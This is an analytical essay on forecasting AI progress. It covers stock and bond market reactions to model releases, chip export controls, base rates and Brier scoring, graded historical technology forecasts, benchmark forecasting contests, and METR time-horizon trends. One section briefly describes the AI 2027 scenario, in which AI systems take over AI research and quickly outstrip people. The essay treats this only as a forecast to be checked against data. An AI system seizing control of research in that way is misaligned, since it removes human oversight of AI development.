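Comparing companies' share prices helps explain why a market fell. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and the S&P 500 again fell 1.5%. This time Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of competing models, fell 35.1%. Taboga argues that DeepSeek's low costs were news about how many chips AI needs, whereas Kimi K3, whose prices were much closer to those of the leading US models, was news about one more competitor. He treats this as an interpretation because a war and a wider fall in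 chip shares overlapped with the release of Kimi K3.

Pooling events also helps to measure their effects. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. In simple theory, both faster growth and a risk of human extinction should raise long-term interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be richer or to die. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence sooner.

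Bond investors apparently responded to AI news, but it's unclear what they concluded. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or extreme abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Other explanations are that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of them, or that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

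Event studies also miss whatever arrives gradually. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices follow growth in AI use. Shares in the top fifth returned 0.60% a week more than those in the bottom fifth. When they excluded weeks in which leading companies released models, the gap was still 0.34% a week.

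### The scaling wall and the GPT-5 launch

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI had hit a "scaling wall".

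The reports were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, where loss had stalled, but they were a poor basis for forecasting capability. Capability kept rising through 2025 as reinforcement learning replaced pretraining as the main driver. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, came from reinforcement learning.

GPT-5 disappointed people for a different reason. Its name invited comparison with GPT-4, and it scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but only about one point higher than the earlier o3. The New Yorker ran an article headlined "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" When companies release models every few months, each improvement will usually look small even if the trend is steep.

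At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would have risen from GPT-5's 137 minutes to about four hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above that in the same month, even allowing for its wide error bars. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 to 166 in the 13 months after GPT-5's launch, roughly in line with the recent trend.

### Export controls as a shock to a driver

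A government can directly change the supply of chips, whereas a disappointing launch does not. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese buyers. It performs about 15% as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100 and is better suited to running models than to training them. A company with H20s would therefore have about a seventh of the training compute it would have with the same number of H100s, a gap equal to 14 months of growth at 5× a year.

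The effect on DeepSeek was probably smaller. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation (a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s), and guesses that the largest US companies had two or three times as many. At a growth rate of 5× a year, that is a gap of five to eight months. He expected the gap to widen greatly with the next generation of chips, in which case the effect of the controls would be a slope change rather than a level shift.

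Eighteen months later, Chinese models had not obviously fallen further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index when it came out. The shortage may instead have limited how many customers developers could serve, since Moonshot paused new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity. Chinese developers may also have made up for missing compute by training on other models' answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two others of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data. Capability scores are therefore a weak measure of how the controls affected the supply of chips.

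*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* treats the controls as a pressure that pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. Amodei denies that they were the main cause. There is no otherwise identical company with unlimited chips to compare DeepSeek with.

The effect on Nvidia was large but brief. When the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, roughly 15% of what it would otherwise have earned. Its revenue nearly doubled over the next year, so the loss equalled about three months of growth. By November 2026, Nvidia was forecasting revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). While chips are scarce, other buyers take the chips that China cannot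 buy, so the controls probably changed who had the compute much more than how much the world had.

### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters predict events such as rule changes by starting from a *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. A trend line doesn't show when the next change will come. Suppose a government has changed its chip export rules three times in four years, or 0.75 times a year. The expected number of changes in the next six months is 0.375. If changes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none is e^(−0.375), or 69%, so the chance of at least one is 31%.

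With only three events, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.15 to 2.2 changes a year, so the chance of at least one change within six months could be anywhere from 7% to 67%. The assumption that the changes are independent is also doubtful, because rule changes come in clusters. For example, the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and moved to allow sales again that summer. A forecaster would raise the estimate during negotiations and lower it if both sides had just settled.

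The choice of *reference class*, the set of past events that count as similar, can matter more than the arithmetic. Counting every company that officials add to a restricted list would give a far higher rate than counting only rules that stop sales of a major chip. The same problem arises with reports that a trend has ended. DeepSeek, the scaling wall and GPT-5 were all false alarms about the overall trend, but people remember them partly because they were false alarms. A fair reference class would also include the mid-2000s, when engineers correctly warned that clock speeds would stop rising.

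### Pooling and scoring forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves them. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.39. The squared error of their average forecast, 40%, is 0.36. By this measure, the average forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters on average, and the advantage equals the variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore gains nothing if everyone has read the same article and reached the same number.

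A *prediction market* combines people's forecasts by letting them trade contracts on an event. If a contract pays $1 when the rules change and costs 31 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 31%. This works less well for distant events. At an interest rate of 4%, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth only 89 cents today, so unless the market pays interest, traders have little reason to pay more than that, even for a contract that is almost sure to pay out. The price of a thinly traded contract can also reflect the views of only a few people.

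The squared error used above is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probability. The 31% forecast scores 0.48 if the rules change and 0.10 if they don't. If 31% is the true chance, that averages 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

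Luck easily hides a difference that small. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 95 independent questions of this kind, so having correctly dismissed the scaling wall is almost no evidence of forecasting skill.

### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The forecasts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Most questions in the forecasting tournaments he helped run from 2011 to 2015 closed within a year. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. Skill extended how far ahead people could forecast from months to perhaps a year, which is short compared with the decades over which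 cost trends have held.

Accuracy falls faster for some questions than for others. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Some questions get easier over longer periods. In the export example, the chance of at least one rule change is 31% over six months but 95% over four years, so forecasters can be confident that a change will come while having very little idea when.

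### Do forecasters overreact to AI news?

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for overreaction and underreaction that uses only a record of changing forecasts. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability, added up until the question is settled, should on average equal *p* · (1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 31%, this is 0.21, or about five moves of 20 percentage points each. Forecasters whose totals are regularly higher than the formula gives are overreacting, and those whose totals are regularly lower are underreacting.

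There is little direct evidence on whether people overreact or underreact to AI news, and it is mixed. Adelabu and Popoola (2026), in *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns*, found that the volatility of chip shares responded more to bad AI news than to good, but a strong reaction is not necessarily an excessive one. Andrews and Farboodi found a hint of underreaction. Some releases moved Metaculus's date for general AI later, but on other questions, such as whether AI would reach human level before 2040, even these releases on average moved forecasts toward faster progress. Unbiased forecasts shouldn't keep moving in a predictable direction, so forecasters may have been expecting too little each time. But the forecasts may also have drifted back between releases, which would be rational if each month without news was mildly disappointing.

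Laboratory experiments by Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will make too much of a clumsy launch and too little of several years of steady results.

### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner claims that such swings follow a regular pattern. In its *hype cycle*, introduced in 1995, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall sharply into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover slowly as people learn what it is good for.

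Attention to single events rises and falls. On the social network Bluesky, the surge of posts about DeepSeek had faded by March 1, 2025, less than six weeks after R1's release. Gartner's claim of a later recovery is more doubtful. The Economist examined the record in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered.

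Gartner's chart is also hard to test. Its vertical axis has no units, and analysts decide where to place each technology, so two people could disagree about whether something had passed its peak and have no measurement to settle it. In August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched, Gartner placed generative AI at the start of the trough. A year later, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was more than three times its level at the start of 2026. Anyone who took the trough as a forecast of spending or capability would have been badly wrong, though some companies may well have been disillusioned with their own AI projects.

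## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Scoring a forecast requires a precise claim, a date and a reliable record of what happened. Many old forecasts about technology lack at least one of these. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can grade it without first deciding how accurate a "reliable" forecast has to be. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to check.

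Even a precise forecast that came true may have been easy to make. Comparing it with a simple alternative, such as a straight line through past data, helps test this, but Muehlhauser found that the comparison is rarely possible for past long-range forecasts.

### Predictions for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) recruited eight judges with experience in a range of scientific fields to grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The judges used a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Okay" and "Not Yet" down to "What?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the predictions received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.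 The best predictions included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these predictions. If they meant that each had a 90% chance of coming true, their Brier score (the average squared error of their probabilities) was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Their wording is somewhat ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident. He points out that they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83%, to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have considered the main list likelier than that.

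About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that the capabilities of these technologies were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs were falling. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. Visible trends can also end, as the rise in processor clock speeds did.

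### Do trend methods beat expert opinion?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

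The events experts predicted were still the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were best at predicting when. When these forecasters got the timing wrong, they expected technologies too early about as often as too late.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, described the project's data in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

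Muehlhauser is not convinced by the comparison with random guessing. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess is right a third of the time. A prediction that a certain kind of robot will be in use by 2010 has no such obvious baseline.

The comparison between methods has a similar weakness. A forecaster can extrapolate a trend only for a quantity that someone has already tracked, and such quantities may be easier to predict by any method. To find out which method is better, researchers need forecasts of the same quantity from both. The hindcasts on energy costs had these, and the trend models beat the experts. For AI, the best evidence comes from contests and surveys in which many people answered the same questions in advance.

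### The benchmark contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
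|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave probability distributions as well as single numbers, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

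Forecasters could not have drawn a useful trend line for MATH in 2021, because the benchmark was new and the record was only 6.9%. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggests looking at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their introduction. On one of these, LAMBADA, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which is almost exactly what later happened on MATH. But the commenter chose this example after the MATH scores had risen, and other benchmarks may have improved much more slowly.

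The size of the miss was also partly luck. Google's Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Still, other skilled forecasters made the same mistake. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 record would be higher than the score actually reached in 2022.

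### Better forecasts in the second year

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judges that Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

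Because he had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right about the causes. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought they could easily add 14 points together. The gain was 18 points. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models.

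A larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered some of the same benchmarks. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The 172 questions covered AI and other subjects, from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, and 38 now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

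That average covers many subjects and may hide a difference between superforecasters and experts on AI. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. The record passed that level a year early. The superforecasters had not taken account of Minerva, whose results came out around the time they were making their first forecasts. The AI experts had, and their final median forecast for 2024 was 80%. Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters, but before the 2024 results were in.

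### The survey for 2025

By the start of 2025, forecasters had seen several years of fast progress. The AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, asked 421 people to predict AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The starting scores in the table include o3's, which OpenAI announced while the survey was running.

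| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | slightly low |
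| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

These forecasters already expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But their forecasts were still too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them.

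The large misses had different causes. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies not to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, so the error was partly about company behavior rather than AI. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores would soon approach the benchmark's practical ceiling. But Epoch AI later found that the models in its own tests had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to outscore all of them combined.

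Trends were again hard to extrapolate for some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, o3 had just raised the record from 2% to 24%, and anyone extending the trend would have had to decide whether to expect more jumps of that size.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that models would give people with little training much help in making such weapons, and GPT-5.2 seems to have proved them wrong. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

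Respondents' accuracy over one year revealed little about their long-range views. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The groups running the survey have since launched another for 2026, but they can't score it fully until the year ends.

### Revenue and public concern

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, a much larger miss than on most of the benchmarks. This is partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined total was about $6.4 billion.

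The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion figure given in the survey, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. If respondents took that figure as the end-of-year total, about half of their error on a logarithmic scale came from the outdated figure and the other half from underestimating growth.

Combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, according to Todd. At the same rate, it would have grown from $6.4 billion to about $20 billion by the end of 2025. That estimate is closer to the actual figure than the median forecast was, but still a third too low.

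Trend lines were too low again in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic started the year with combined annualised revenue of $30 billion. Growth at the 2024 rate would have brought that to about $59 billion by August, and growth at the 2025 rate of 4.7-fold a year to about $74 billion. The actual figure was $105 billion. As with the survey, extending the most recent growth rate would have given the best forecast.

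Public concern about AI rose much less than the survey's respondents expected. The share of Americans who named computers or technological change as the country's most important problem rose from around 0.4% to 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been far closer than the median forecast of 2%. Some of the respondents who gave much higher figures expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. In contrast, respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

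### Two trend lines for the time horizon

METR's time horizons allow a cleaner comparison, because METR had published two possible growth rates by mid-2025. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a long-run doubling time of seven months, but says it may have shortened to four months in 2024.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025. The table projects each rate forward 20 months, to November 2026, starting from both that estimate and a rounded value of one hour.

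| Doubling time | Forecast starting from 50 minutes | Forecast starting from 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours | 32 hours |

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. Starting from one hour, the faster line was off by a factor of 1.2 and the slower line by a factor of almost 4. Both were far closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by a factor of 27. But the choice of past period to extrapolate from changed the forecast more than fourfold.

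The slower line turned out to be wrong, but in mid-2025 there were good reasons to choose it. It used six years of data, while the faster one relied on a single year and a handful of models. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts of technology costs became more accurate with more years of data, which favored the slower line.

The comparison is inexact because METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of tasks. The slower line would have done equally well if the new tasks had inflated the result by a factor of about 1.8. This is possible, since METR's previous change of tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but the effect would have to be larger this time.

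Early in 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted the faster pace but predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure for software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. She explains her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months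 early* (2026).

Within weeks, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor's release. The estimate was very noisy, but she had other evidence. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

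METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast than to her revised one. Another month of progress at METR's latest rate would raise it only to about 33 hours, still within her original range of 15 to 40. So far, the revision seems to have made her forecast worse.

This is not quite a fair test of the revised forecast, because Cotra was predicting results on tasks like METR's old ones, which were already too easy to measure the best models well. Neither forecast covered the new tasks. But 100 hours is almost four times the reported figure, and METR's usual error bars of about a factor of two would not explain a gap that large.

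The year's results also weaken the case for always extending the fastest recent trend. Opus 4.5's figure was five hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would raise that to 16 hours a year later, and doubling every four months would raise it to 40. METR's figure is about midway between these on a logarithmic scale. The faster trend fit clearly better over 20 months, but neither fit clearly better over the last 12. The comparison is again rough because the tasks changed.

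### AI 2027 and work inside the companies

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Naam compares it with the same internal data from OpenAI and Google that he used to check benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implied that models could do tasks 111 times as long as those they managed at OpenAI and 114 times as long as at Google. By this measure, it greatly overestimated AI's abilities. Benchmark-based estimates of task length were also too high, but by only about a third as much.

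Naam finds an even larger gap when he estimates the time horizon of the best models as of September 1, 2026 from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

Some of this gap probably comes from the conversion rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work. Naam's 26.7 hours appears to be for 80% success, whereas METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, which is much easier to reach. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours for 50% success but one hour for 80%. If the same ratio holds for newer models, 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about two hours at 80%, which would be ten times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 133 times.

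A tenfold gap is still large, and OpenAI's own findings are consistent with it. Newsroom America reports that the company's models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam discusses several objections to his comparison, including that the capabilities index may be the wrong basis, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

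Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think reality is also ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario in how much AI speeds up AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* starts from METR's estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It concludes that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The scenario did not reach this speedup until five months later.

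In August 2026 they had published forecasts from a detailed model of AI progress. Even the version with the most aggressive assumptions, those of Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR is right, the model was much too conservative, even though November was only three months away.

But this outcome is an uncertain estimate. If AI's own share of the acceleration were 44%, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. The August forecast would then look more accurate, and the five-month lead would shrink.

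*AI 2027* could overestimate how quickly the length of real tasks AI can complete will grow, yet underestimate how much AI will speed up research. Researchers can give an agent many short tasks, check the results and discard the failures, so an agent that reliably completes only 12-minute tasks might still save them a lot of time. In that case, a forecaster can't work out how much AI speeds up research from time horizons alone.

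Forecasters have little past data on how well AI does real work. On METR's task of designing new AI evaluations, the best models' work was "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Work by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff still found none of it useful. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.
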